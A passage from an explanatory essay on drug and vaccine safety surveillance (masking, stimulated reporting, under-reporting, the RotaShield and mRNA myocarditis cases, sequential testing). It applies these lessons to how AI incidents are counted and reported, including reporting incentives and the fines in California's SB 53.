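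Wiseman and another witness at the April hearing claimed that the FDA had missed 96% of the flags for Pfizer's vaccine and 91% of those for Moderna's. This claim doesn't hold up well because, according to the fact-check, the counts come from different countries' reports, date ranges and cutoffs, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to masking. In one of Wiseman's own comparisons, covering 21 pairs of vaccines and events, Harpaz and colleagues found eight flags before correcting for masking, and the FDA found one. Neither count included the correction, so masking can't easily explain the difference. The Harpaz study used worldwide reports and a threshold of 1, while the FDA used US reports and a threshold of 2.

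Wiseman also complains of too little follow-up on the 163 flags that the FDA's method produced for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, but they also show that the method could still raise flags. The theory of masking roughly predicts this, because far fewer people had that vaccine and its main problem, the clotting syndrome, was not shared with Pfizer's and Moderna's.

Johnson's statement also relies on raw counts of reported deaths, and says that no sophisticated mathematical model was needed to see the harm. This undercuts the case against the FDA, because masking would not matter if raw counts were a reliable guide to harm. The fact-check estimates that, with 670 million doses given in the United States, about 55,000 deaths would occur within three days of a dose by chance alone. VAERS received about 11,300 reports of deaths within three days of a dose, some of them from abroad.

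The charge of concealment is harder to judge than the statistics. The emails show officials stopping a colleague's safety analysis partly because opponents of vaccination might use it, which is a bad reason to stop one, and some officials avoiding written records. They don't show that those officials believed the vaccines were causing the flagged harms and hid it. Nair's explanation is plausible, but it was written two years later and doesn't excuse the CDC, whose check was simple and already part of its procedures.

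The FDA is now also accused of suppressing evidence of safety. Under its current leadership, it has blocked publication of its own studies supporting the safety of COVID-19 and shingles vaccines, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Food and Drug Administration Blocked Publication of Agency Studies* (2026). Publishing the results of routine screening on a fixed schedule would make it harder to suppress evidence of either harm or safety.

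### How much time masking cost

Myocarditis is the best test, because later studies confirmed that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines cause it, mostly in teenage boys and young men. Wiseman gives the dates when Harpaz and colleagues' method would have flagged it. The table compares those dates with what happened.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | Moderna flag, with the correction for masking and a lower threshold |
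| 18 February | Moderna flag, with the correction alone |
| 28 February | Israel asks US agencies for information about myocarditis |
| 5 March | Pfizer flag, with the correction and a lower threshold |
| April | Israel reports the risk |
| 27 May | US officials announce a signal |
| 28 May (approximately) | Pfizer flag, with the correction alone |
| June | The FDA adds a warning to both vaccines' labelling |

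Correcting for masking would have flagged Moderna's vaccine about 14 weeks before the US announcement. For Pfizer's vaccine, the correction would have given an earlier flag only when combined with a lower threshold, which would also have raised more false alarms about everything else. Harpaz and colleagues did this analysis in retrospect, knowing which events mattered, so the dates probably make the method look better than it is.

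Even so, a few weeks could have mattered. On 17 May the CDC's outside advisers, who were considering Pfizer's vaccine for teenagers, heard that myocarditis reports did not differ from expected rates. A flag might have led them to ask more about myocarditis. In Undark's *How the U.S. Government Monitors Vaccine Safety* (2025), the biostatistician Jeffrey Morris says that weighing the vaccine's benefit against its risk may be a closer call for teenage boys than for other groups, depending on the rates of COVID-19 and myocarditis.

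Several other flags have less support. The fact-check cites studies of US Medicare patients, most of them over 65, that covered 3.4 million people after their first vaccinations and 6.2 million after a booster. They found no increased risk of Bell's palsy, heart attack, low platelets, a serious clotting disorder or heart inflammation. But a study of 99 million people in eight countries linked the Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca vaccines to heart inflammation. It also linked AstraZeneca's first dose to Guillain–Barré syndrome and a rare clot in the brain.

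The two studies disagree about heart inflammation probably because the Medicare patients were too old to show it. A negative result in older people is therefore weaker evidence about younger people, including for Bell's palsy. The Medicare list omits sudden cardiac death and pulmonary infarction, so it can't show whether those flags were true. Some of the flags that Szarfman's critics and supporters argue about were false, and at least one, which the CDC's check also raised, was true, but no one could have told from the reports alone which flags were true.

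### When publicity brings in reports

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, law or novelty rather than by more harm. All three applied to COVID-19 vaccines, because they were new, the news covered them daily, and anyone who gave a dose had to report a death that followed it, whatever the apparent cause.

The effect is clear in reports of events that vaccines don't cause. Morris (2025), in *The Complementary Components of the U.S. Vaccine Safety Monitoring System*, plots VAERS reports of sunburn, toothache, abnormal dreams and X-rays of limbs. All of them rose sharply in 2021, often tenfold or more. Google searches for "VAERS" rose nearly 100-fold after the vaccines arrived, to more than 20 times their previous peak. One study he cites found that 2021 accounted for nearly half of all reports filed since 1990. Some of that increase reflects the huge number of doses.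 But a graph of VAERS reports for almost any health problem would show a spike in 2021, and social media accounts have used such graphs as evidence of harm.

People are also more likely to report events that happen soon after a dose. In a study from the 1990s, 45% of the events in VAERS happened on the day of vaccination and another 20% on the day after. Reports of sunburn follow the same pattern, so a cluster of reports in the first few days is weak evidence that the vaccine caused the events.

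If publicity doubled every kind of report about every product, the ROR wouldn't change, but selective publicity can imitate a signal or hide one. Suppose a television programme links drug X to liver injury, and 20 more patients report liver injuries they would otherwise not have reported. In the original table, with no new vaccine, drug X's ROR would double from 5.3 to 10.6 although nobody else had been harmed. If the programme is instead about drug X in general, and 1,000 people write in about headaches and nausea, the 20 liver reports become a smaller share of the drug's total and the ROR falls to 2.6. Morris notes a related weakness of the PRR, which can miss problems when a vaccine increases many different events at once, because each one dilutes the others.

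Analysts can look for stimulated reporting by checking whether reports of events that the product couldn't plausibly cause have risen too. They can also compare the date of each event with the date of its report. If many of the new reports describe events from months before the television programme, the programme probably prompted them.

Those reports are still worth keeping. After Israel's announcement, American doctors knew to consider myocarditis in a young man with chest pain. Some of the reports they then sent in would have described real cases that they had previously missed. Stimulated reports can be accurate, but a rise in their number doesn't show that the harm is becoming more common.

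### One dominant chatbot

A drug safety database full of reports about a few similar products was an emergency in 2021, but this would be normal for an AI database because a handful of assistants have most of the users.

In the invented table of four AI assistants, 14 of model C's 1,000 reports were about deleted files, and its ROR was 7.1. Suppose the developer of model A, the most popular one, lets it work directly on users' files. Another 10,000 reports about A arrive, 300 of them about deletions, and C's ROR drops to 0.8. Investigators would be right to deal with A first, since far more people are losing files to it. But C is still deleting files as often as before, and its developer could cite the low ratio as evidence that nothing is wrong.

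Leaving out model A's reports returns C's ROR to 7.1. With little work, an agency could rerun its whole analysis without each of the largest products in turn and look for flags that appear only when one is left out. It would need to make this a fixed routine, since the CDC had a written procedure for a second check and still didn't carry it out for over a year.

Faults are harder to detect when several products inherit them from one underlying model. A bad update could cause the same failure in a customer service bot, a tutoring app and a coding tool, and reports about each would raise the background rate against which the others are judged, as happened with Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines. Analysts could correct for this by grouping the products, if companies had to disclose which model they use.

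Stimulated reporting might be worse for AI than for medicines. A patient who hears about a side effect can't easily produce it on purpose, but a user who sees a viral post about a chatbot's strange answer can type the same question and get that answer within seconds. Hundreds of people might then report a failure that few would have come across on their own. Their reports would be true and would help an engineer reproduce the fault, but the number of reports would mostly reflect how widely the post had spread. Complaints about billing or slow responses could serve as the equivalent of sunburn. If they rise at the same time, the increase in reports of the failure is probably due more to attention than to a new fault.

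### Counting AI incidents from the news

The best-known AI incident collections rely on journalists. The AI Incident Database depends on news stories that the public sends in. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and group such stories from news sites around the world. Both are very unlikely to count an event that the press didn't cover.

Stanford's annual AI Index, which tracks the AI Incident Database, counted 233 new incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%.

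Counts like these show that particular failures happen. One well-documented case of a chatbot encouraging a suicide is enough to prove that chatbots can do this, and a regulator can use the case to decide what to test for. The collections are also useful for deciding what categories a reporting form should have.

These counts can't show that AI became 55% more harmful in a year. In 2025, more people used AI, they used it for more things, and more newspaper reporters covered it. Any of these could raise the count even if the risk per use had fallen. The count also isn't weighted by severity, so a fake video of a politician and a death can each add one to the total. Counts are also unreliable for comparing companies, because editors are more likely to run a story about a famous chatbot than the same story about an obscure one.

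Dividing the number of incidents by the number of news articles about AI would remove some of the effect of press attention, but it would not correct for changes in what journalists consider newsworthy. The first time a lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot invented, it makes headlines around the world, but by the hundredth time it may not make the local paper. The count for a harm can therefore fall while the harm becomes routine.

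## Under-reporting and what it distorts

Under-reporting is the share of real events that never reach the reporting system. Newspapers stop covering a harm once it becomes routine, and doctors and patients often never report it. For drugs, the unreported share is usually large, and it varies so much from one harm to another that analysts can't correct for it by multiplying every report count by the same number.

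### How much goes missing

Researchers measure under-reporting by comparing reports with a more thorough count of the same harms. For example, they might search the records of every patient on a hospital ward for drug reactions, then check how many of those reactions had been reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of this general kind from 12 countries. Across the studies, a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

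Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, though only in some settings. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious or severe ones. In hospitals, it was still 95% for serious or severe reactions. Across 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

Researchers still use these figures because they lack better ones. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, published in June 2026, repeats the 2006 estimate that people report 5–10% of reactions, and describes the true extent as unknown. A single percentage also hides wide variation. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) used data on how many patients took each drug to estimate what share of known side effects reached FAERS. For statins, the share ranged from roughly 0.01% to 44%, depending on the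 side effect.

Vaccine researchers can measure under-reporting better because the CDC and several large health care organisations run the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which connects vaccination records to patients' later diagnoses. In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) divided the rate of an event in VAERS by its rate in those health records. For example, VAERS received 1.31 reports of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, per million doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The health records had 5.14 cases per million, so VAERS captured about 25% of cases.

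The table combines some of their results with results from two older studies they cite. The polio and rash figures come from Rosenthal and Chen (1995), *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events*.

| Event | Vaccine | Share that reached VAERS |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis | 2009 pandemic flu | 76% |
| Polio caused by the vaccine | Oral polio | 68% |
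| Guillain–Barré syndrome | Human papillomavirus (HPV) | 64% |
| Intussusception (the bowel folds into itself) | Rotavirus | 47% |
| Anaphylaxis | MMR | 25% |
| Anaphylaxis | Flu, all types | 13% |
| Guillain–Barré syndrome | 2012–13 seasonal flu | 12% |
| Rash | MMR | Under 1% |

Severity explains only part of the difference in reporting rates. People are more likely to report paralysis than a rash, but the rates for serious events in the table still range from 12% to 76%. Publicity may explain some of the rest, since health officials encouraged doctors to report during the 2009 pandemic.

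Some of these percentages are much less certain than they look. The 64% for Guillain–Barré syndrome after the HPV vaccine depends on a single case among 2.8 million doses in the health records, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per million. At that rate, VAERS would have captured only about 11% of cases. Each anaphylaxis figure rests on two to five cases in the health records, except the 13% for flu vaccines, which rests on 17.

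Even severe reactions can go unreported. Over six years, Canadian hospitals treated 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a skin reaction that justifies a closer look after a single report. Doctors reported 4% of them to the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Listing events for special attention doesn't help with cases that are never reported.

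### Why doctors don't report

The doctor who sees the harm may not know the patient used the product. Miller and colleagues suggest this is one reason VAERS missed so many cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome. Neurologists and intensive care doctors treat the syndrome, sometimes weeks after the patient got a flu shot at a different clinic.

In a survey of 132 professionals for *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 55 had never reported a reaction. Of these, 43 said they would have reported one if they had recognised it. Some of them had probably treated patients with side effects without recognising them.

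Doctors fail to report adverse reactions for reasons other than not recognizing them. In 1976 Inman called these reasons "seven deadly sins", and researchers have since added to the list. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues looked for these reasons in 65 studies for their 2023 paper, *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*.

| Reason | Share of studies that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
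|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report or how, or thinking only serious reactions count | 86% | 38% |
| No time, no interest, or forgetting | 85% | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are already known to be safe | 46% | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Belief that nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible | 34% | 34% |
| No form to hand | 34% | 37% |
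| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9% | 29% |

The first column partly reflects what the researchers chose to ask. Few studies mention lack of feedback, but nearly a third of respondents cite it in those that do. The surveys also cover only people who were willing to answer, and none of the 65 studies adequately described those who weren't. García-Abeijon and colleagues found that attitudes had changed little since their first review in 2009.

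Observers who spent 238 hours with clinicians saw them investigate 65 suspected adverse drug events. The clinicians recorded the events in patients' charts so that colleagues would know, but reported none to an outside agency. Reporting them would have meant writing everything twice. In *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, a November 2026 episode of the podcast Drug Safety Matters, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann argues that remedies for under-reporting fail because they overlook what doctors care about most, the patient in front of them. He would improve how health records document reactions, since doctors already have a reason to fill those in.

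### What trials of remedies achieved

The best-supported remedy is teaching. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane review, found that an education session with a reminder card and a report form roughly tripled the number of reports (confidence interval 1.5 to 5.9 times), though the reviewers rate the evidence as low-certainty. Reports of unexpected reactions, which are the most useful to regulators, increased nearly fivefold.

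If a course triples the share of reactions that doctors report, from 6% to 18%, the other 82% still go unreported. The gains also fade. In a trial described in *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, staff at one medical centre received lectures, posters, online lessons and reminders. During the campaign they were about 74 times as likely to report as staff at two other centres, but reporting then gradually declined.

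Easier reporting seems to help too, but the evidence is thin. In one study, adding questions about drug reactions to a hospital discharge form roughly doubled the number of reports. Shalviri and colleagues could not tell whether links to the form in electronic records, financial incentives, fines or government regulations had any effect. None of their 15 studies counted false reports, so we don't know how much the extra reports burdened the people who had to read them.

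### When the missing reports cancel out

Regulators can still find signals in a database that is missing nine out of ten reactions. In *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* (2002), van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues worked out which kinds of under-reporting distort the reporting odds ratio (ROR).

Suppose the chance that someone reports a harm is a product factor times an event factor. The product factor might be high for a new drug that doctors are watching closely. The event factor might be high for a death and low for an upset stomach. Let p and p′ be the product factors for drug X and for all other drugs, and e and e′ the event factors for liver injury and for all other events. If the true numbers of cases in the four cells are A, B, C and D, the database will on average contain:

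| | Liver injury | No liver injury |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | A × p × e | B × p × e′ |
| All other drugs | C × p′ × e | D × p′ × e′ |

ROR = (A × p × e × D × p′ × e′) / (B × p × e′ × C × p′ × e) = (A × D) / (B × C)

Every factor appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel. The ratio is the same as if people had reported everything.

Now add a factor k that applies only to liver injury with drug X. It appears above the line and nowhere below, so the ROR becomes k times the true ratio. (Van der Heijden and colleagues spread this factor over all four cells, so in their formula it appears to the fourth power, but the effect is the same.)

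The next table shows this with numbers. The true cases are five times the reports in the original example of drug X.

| What people report | X, liver injury | X, other events | Other drugs, liver injury | Other drugs, other events | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 4,900 | 1,900 | 493,100 | 5.3 |
| One case in five | 20 | 980 | 380 | 98,620 | 5.3 |
| The same, but twice as much about drug X | 40 | 1,960 | 380 | 98,620 | 5.3 |
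| The same, but twice as much about liver injury | 40 | 980 | 760 | 98,620 | 5.3 |
| Both of these at once | 80 | 1,960 | 760 | 98,620 | 5.3 |
| One in five, but a quarter as much about liver injury with X | 5 | 980 | 380 | 98,620 | 1.3 |
| One in five, but three times as much about liver injury with X | 60 | 980 | 380 | 98,620 | 15.9 |

In the sixth row the drug is as dangerous as before, but the ROR's interval is 0.5 to 3.2, so an analyst wouldn't flag it. A factor of 3, as in the last row, would also give a harmless drug an ROR of 3.

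Van der Heijden and colleagues give hair loss as a real example. Doctors and patients rarely report it with chemotherapy, because they expect it and accept it from a treatment that may save the patient's life. Terbinafine, a drug for fungal infections, causes hair loss much less often, but the Dutch reporting centre receives relatively many reports of it. People who take terbinafine mostly want nicer-looking nails, and they are much less willing to lose their hair for that.

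The ROR can also be distorted when people don't report one particular drug and event differently, because the "other events" column mixes serious harms with trivial ones. If most of drug X's other side effects are mild headaches, people might report only one in ten of its other side effects instead of one in five. The 980 reports of other events would then fall to 490, and the ROR would double to 10.6.

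The cancellation is exact only for the ROR. In the earlier example, an event makes up half of one drug's harms and a tenth of the harms from other drugs. If people report that event half as often as other events, the proportional reporting ratio rises from 5 to 6.3, while the ROR stays at 9. For rare events the difference is negligible.

Evidence for the simple model is mixed. The National Academies' *Vaccine Safety Forum* (1997) mentions an FDA finding that the US states with the most reports of serious events also had the most reports of lesser ones, which suggests a general willingness to report that applies across events. Miller and colleagues' figures fit the model less well. VAERS captured 76% of anaphylaxis cases and 22% of Guillain–Barré syndrome cases after the pandemic flu vaccine, compared with 13% and 12% after flu vaccines in ordinary seasons. Under the model, both capture rates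 would rise by the same factor, but the rate for anaphylaxis was almost six times higher for the pandemic vaccine and the rate for Guillain–Barré syndrome less than twice as high. These figures rest on a handful of cases, so the mismatch may be partly chance.

The ROR also loses precision when reports are missing, even if the factors cancel perfectly. If people reported only one in 100 of the cases in the table above, drug X would have a single report of liver injury. The ROR would still be about 5.3, but its interval would run from 0.7 to 40.

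A rare harm may produce no reports to analyse. If a drug injures ten people and each injury has a 6% chance of being reported, there is a 54% chance that the regulator receives no reports. The chance that it receives three or more, the usual minimum for a flag, is under 2%.

### Why totals and rates can't be rescued

Under-reporting factors cancel in a ratio of ratios, but not in a plain count. To estimate the true number of cases from 100 reports, an analyst has to know what share of cases was reported. If VAERS captured 68% of cases, as it did with polio, there were about 150. If it captured under 1%, as with rash after MMR, there were more than 10,000. Multiplying every count by 17 because the median study found that 94% of cases went unreported would give the wrong number for nearly every event, and the error would be largest for the most serious ones.

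Comparisons over time have the same problem. Reports could double because harm doubled or because people now report 10% of cases instead of 5%. The number of reports in EudraVigilance has grown a great deal since new European rules took effect in 2012, and the German study attributes this mainly to non-serious reports from patients and other members of the public.

The mix of severities in the reports is misleading too. More than half of FAERS reports are serious, but that doesn't mean half of all side effects are. If only 5% of side effects were serious, and people reported 20% of those and 1% of the mild ones, about half of the reports would be serious. A severity chart drawn from AI incident reports would overstate the share of serious harms in the same way.

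### Who can notice an AI harm

Patients usually know that they took a drug, but many people harmed by AI do not know that AI was involved, and others know but do not want to report the harm.

| Harm | Who could notice it | Why no report may come |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes files | The user, usually quickly | The user has a backup, or blames himself |
| A chatbot gives wrong medical advice | The user, if a doctor later corrects it | Many users never learn that it was wrong |
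| A user becomes dependent on a companion chatbot | Family and friends | The user values the conversations |
| A program wrongly rejects a loan application | The lender, from its records | The applicant sees only a refusal |
| A criminal clones a relative's voice to ask for money | The victim, the relative or the bank | They may think that a human imitated the voice |
| A model helps someone design a weapon | The developer, from its logs | The user wanted the help |

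Users are best placed to report sudden, obvious harms. They are much worse at noticing wrong answers, because someone who could spot the mistake often wouldn't have needed to ask. This is another reason to expect user reports to severely underestimate routine errors.

A rejected loan applicant may not know that a program made the decision, just as a neurologist may not know that a patient had a flu shot. Teaching applicants to recognise AI harms wouldn't help much if the rejection letter doesn't mention the program. Requiring companies to disclose this would help more. Even then, each applicant would see only one refusal, while bias shows up only across thousands of applications. The business that uses the system, often called the deployer, has the records of those applications. A hospital's records might likewise show that a diagnostic program is wrong more often for older patients.

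For some of the gravest events, the developer is the only possible reporter. A person who persuades a model to explain a step in making a chemical weapon has every reason to keep quiet, and there is no victim yet. The developer might find the conversation in its logs, but only if it keeps and searches them. If anyone can download the model's weights, the conversation may take place on the user's own computer, where the developer can't see it. In 2026 outside testers found gaps in a lab's monitoring of its own AI agents, and incidents that go unobserved because of such gaps can't be reported.

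These differences affect the ROR when they are specific to one product and one harm. An assistant with a prominent "report a problem" button will attract more reports of every kind, which cancels out. But if the button appears in the chat window and not when the model works as an agent, users will report fewer of that product's file deletions, and its ROR for file deletions will be too low. Dependence on a companion chatbot is a worse case, because the most dependent users are probably the least likely to complain. If they report dependence a tenth as often as users of ordinary assistants do, a companion app with ten times the odds of causing it would have an ROR of 1.

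### Duties, penalties and protection

Legal duties to report have a poor record in medicine, though they are the obvious answer when one party holds the evidence. US law requires health care providers to report anaphylaxis soon after an MMR shot, yet VAERS received reports of only about a quarter of the cases. This may be partly because few doctors know the rule and nobody checks whether they follow it. After the 2009 pandemic vaccine, VAERS received reports of 55% of Guillain–Barré cases among men in the US military and 15% among civilian men of the same ages. Miller and colleagues think the military's reporting policy may explain the gap, though the figures come from only five military reports and eight civilian ones.

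Companies are easier to supervise than thousands of doctors, but they have more to lose by reporting. *Why are there deadly drugs?* mentions documented cases of drug companies disguising the nature of reactions they reported to regulators. One involved dexfenfluramine, a weight-loss drug that can cause dangerously high blood pressure in the lungs. Gailmard and colleagues expect something similar from AI developers if reporting works against their interests, and warn that even a well-meant mandate could produce superficial compliance.

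A little algebra shows how strong the temptation is. Say that reporting an incident costs a company R, in lawsuits, bad press and lost customers. If it hides the incident, there is a chance q that the truth comes out anyway, and the company then pays R plus a fine F. A company that cares only about money will report if R is less than q × (R + F), which means:

F > R × (1 − q) / q

If half of all hidden incidents come out, the fine has to exceed R, the company's cost of reporting an incident, to make hiding one more expensive than reporting it. If one in 20 comes out, the fine has to exceed 19 times R. California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. At one in 20, that would be enough only for incidents that cost the company less than about $53,000 to report. This leaves out the damage to a company caught in a cover-up, which might well exceed the fine, and the staff who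 would refuse to take part in one. Still, fines alone look weak for harms that only the developer can see, because those are the least likely to come out.

Regulators can also lower R. US drug rules specify that a company's report isn't an admission that its drug caused the event, and an AI law could include the same sentence. The protection that Gailmard and colleagues propose for prompt reporters would also lower R, but it is hard to decide how far it should extend. Protection from regulators' fines would do the public little harm, but protection from lawsuits could leave the victim of a faulty system without compensation because its maker had filed a report. As a compromise, the law could bar the report itself as evidence in court and leave the victim free to prove the case by other means.

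The other approach is to raise the reporting rate, q. Inspectors could do this directly by comparing a sample of a developer's logs with its reports, much as researchers compare hospital records with a drug database. Employees can do it too, and SB 53 protects those who work on critical safety risks if they disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Outside researchers have less protection. They often have to provoke a failure to find it, which may break the company's terms of use and lead them to lose their accounts.

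Ordinary users mostly need a reason to report problems. Doctors complain that they hear nothing after they report, and a user who gets only an automatic thank-you will probably not report again. An app could show users whether anyone had confirmed and fixed the fault. With their consent, it could also attach the relevant conversation so they wouldn't have to describe it. Some would still refuse to share it, particularly if it was about their health or marriage.

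## From a signal to a rate: denominators and confirmation

A parent who hears that a vaccine can cause a bowel obstruction will want to know how likely that is. The risk is the number of children harmed divided by the number vaccinated (the denominator). A reporting database contains neither number, because many cases go unreported and people who feel fine after a dose don't write in.

Unvaccinated children get bowel obstructions too, so regulators estimate how many cases they would expect among the same people without the product and compare that with the number they observe.

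### RotaShield

In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, Wyeth's vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the package insert mentioned the condition and health officials asked doctors to report cases.

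By 2 June 1999, VAERS had 10 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. It had received four for all other vaccines in the previous eight years. By 6 July there were 15. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) compares these reports with the number of infants who would have fallen ill within a week of a dose by coincidence:

expected = doses given × length of the risk period × background rate = 1,500,000 × (7/365) years × 51 per 100,000 infants per year ≈ 14.7

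The background rate came from New York hospital records that predated the vaccine. The agency gave the expected number of cases as 14 to 16. It had 11 comparable reports, of infants vaccinated before June who fell ill within a week. Comparing these numbers directly made the vaccine look slightly protective.

Officials worried anyway, because they knew that many cases never reach VAERS and because the timing was odd. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill between the third and seventh day after a dose, and none fell ill sooner. Coincidental cases would have been spread over the following weeks, and people's habit of reporting whatever happens right after a shot would have brought in cases from the first two days.

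Two other sources pointed the same way. Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, a health care organisation with records on its own patients, found a rate of 314 cases per 100,000 infants per year in the week after a dose, against 45 in infants who never had the vaccine. Minnesota found a rate of 292 in the same period after a dose. The Kaiser rate after a dose is based on one infant, and the Minnesota rate on three.

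On 16 July 1999, the CDC recommended postponing the rotavirus vaccine, although it said the data suggested a causal link but did not establish one. The delay posed little risk to American infants because the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

Larger studies then confirmed the link, as Iskander, Haber and colleagues (2004) recount in *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. One compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 similar infants who didn't. The other followed 463,277 children in managed care organisations, 56,253 of whom had received the vaccine. The risk three to seven days after the first dose was 37 and 30 times as high as without the vaccine, respectively. The confidence intervals were wide, together running from roughly 9 to 110, but well above 1. Vaccinated infants didn't have fewer cases than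 others after the third week, so the vaccine wasn't just bringing forward cases that would have happened anyway.

The studies estimated one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. By the end of the year, VAERS had 112 reports of infants who had fallen ill before mid-August, and reviewers confirmed 98 of them. Most of those reports arrived after the announcement, so the publicity brought in real cases that doctors had seen but not reported.

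Once officials have a rate, they can weigh the vaccine's risk against the disease's, and the result may differ from place to place. Rotavirus killed about 20 children a year in the United States but about 600,000 worldwide, so a one-in-10,000 risk from the vaccine might have been worth taking in a country where the disease often killed. The FDA didn't license another rotavirus vaccine until 2006.

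### Testing every week

Analysts using the Vaccine Safety Datalink can count both the cases and the people vaccinated, which removes some of the guesswork in the RotaShield calculation. The Datalink, which includes the Kaiser plan, also provides health records that researchers use to measure under-reporting.

The CDC wanted to use these records to detect the next problem like RotaShield's early, so its partners began testing the data every week. Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If 52 weekly tests were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless vaccine would have a 93% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in a year. The real tests aren't independent, because each adds a week to the data already tested, so the chance is lower but still far above 5%.

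Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe the usual solution, a statistic with the unwieldy name of maximized sequential probability ratio test. Suppose analysts have observed c cases and would expect u without any effect of the vaccine. For any relative risk RR, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly c cases. Dividing that by the probability when RR is 1 gives

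likelihood ratio = e^((1 − RR) × u) × RR^c

The ratio is largest when RR equals c/u, the relative risk that fits the data best. Putting that in and taking the logarithm gives the test statistic:

c ln(c/u) − (c − u)

With 15 cases against an expected 5, the log-likelihood ratio is 15 × ln 3 − 10, or about 6.5. Analysts compare it with a critical value that accounts for every planned look at the data. At the 5% level, the critical value ranges from 2.85, if surveillance ends when the expected count reaches 1, to 4.32, if it ends at 1,000. A result of 6.5 is a signal under any of these plans.

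Testing every week requires a higher threshold than testing once. With 5 cases expected, a single test would reject chance at 10 observed cases, but 10 cases score only 1.9 here. If weekly testing is planned to continue until 20 cases are expected, the critical value is 3.63, and the count has to reach 13 when 5 are expected.

Applied in hindsight to RotaShield with the New York background rate, the statistic is about 1.0 for Kaiser's single case and 2.8 for Minnesota's three, just below the lowest critical value. None of the three sources available in July 1999 would have passed the test by itself, and the CDC acted because the sources agreed.

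Without a further rule, one very early case can trigger a signal. Kulldorff and Silva show that requiring at least three to six cases before signaling has almost no downside, because it allows a lower critical value later on. When a vaccine doubles the risk and surveillance runs to 20 expected cases, requiring six cases raises the chance of detecting the problem from 92% to 95% and slightly shortens the average time to detection.

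The test depends heavily on u, the expected number, and if u is wrong, the signal is wrong. The system's developers discovered this when they tried the test on an old whooping cough vaccine. The vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its newer replacement, though trials had led them to expect more. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, seizure rates in the records had been drifting over time, most likely because the health plans had become better at collecting data.

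Records also change as late diagnoses and corrections come in. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (2026) points out that most sequential methods assume the data used in earlier tests stay fixed.

A signal from weekly testing therefore still needs a proper study to check it, and often doesn't get one. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (2025), a review of 18 studies of this kind, found that two thirds stopped at detection.

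### Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines

By May 2021 Israel's health ministry had counted 136 definite or probable cases of myocarditis after Pfizer's vaccine. The dispute over statistical masking in VAERS is partly about whether American regulators should have seen the problem sooner. To find out how large the risk was, and for whom, researchers needed denominators, meaning the number of people vaccinated in each group.

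By June 2021 there had been about 1,226 US reports of myocarditis after 296 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, or roughly 4 per million. That average was a poor guide to most people's risk. *COVID-19 Vaccination and the Rate of Immune and Autoimmune Adverse Events* estimates 40.6 cases per million second doses for males aged 12 to 29, and 2.4 for older men. In the younger group, a million vaccinations would prevent about 560 hospital stays, 138 admissions to intensive care and six deaths from COVID-19. Based on those figures, US officials kept recommending the vaccines.

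Averaging across ages also made the weekly tests less sensitive. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021) describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink monitored 23 serious outcomes among 10.2 million members of eight health plans, with an average age of 49. To avoid relying on old background rates, the researchers compared people in the first three weeks after a dose with people in the following three weeks. CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service, reported that none of the 23 outcomes met the criteria for a signal across all ages. But among people aged 12 to 39, there were 6.3 extra cases of myocarditis per million doses in the first week, according to ContagionLive.

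VAERS reports of myocarditis were more reliable than their reputation suggests. Of 1,991 reports, 1,626 met the formal case definition, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24*. Rates based on these reports were still misleading in one important respect. The table compares these rates with the extra cases that *Age and sex-specific risks of myocarditis and pericarditis* found in French health records, all per 100,000 second doses.

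| Group and vaccine | US reports to VAERS | Extra cases in French records |
|---|---|---|
| Boys, Pfizer | 7.1 (ages 12–15), 10.6 (ages 16–17) | 1.9 (ages 12–17) |
| Men aged 18–24, Pfizer | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Men aged 18–24, Moderna | 5.6 | 17 |

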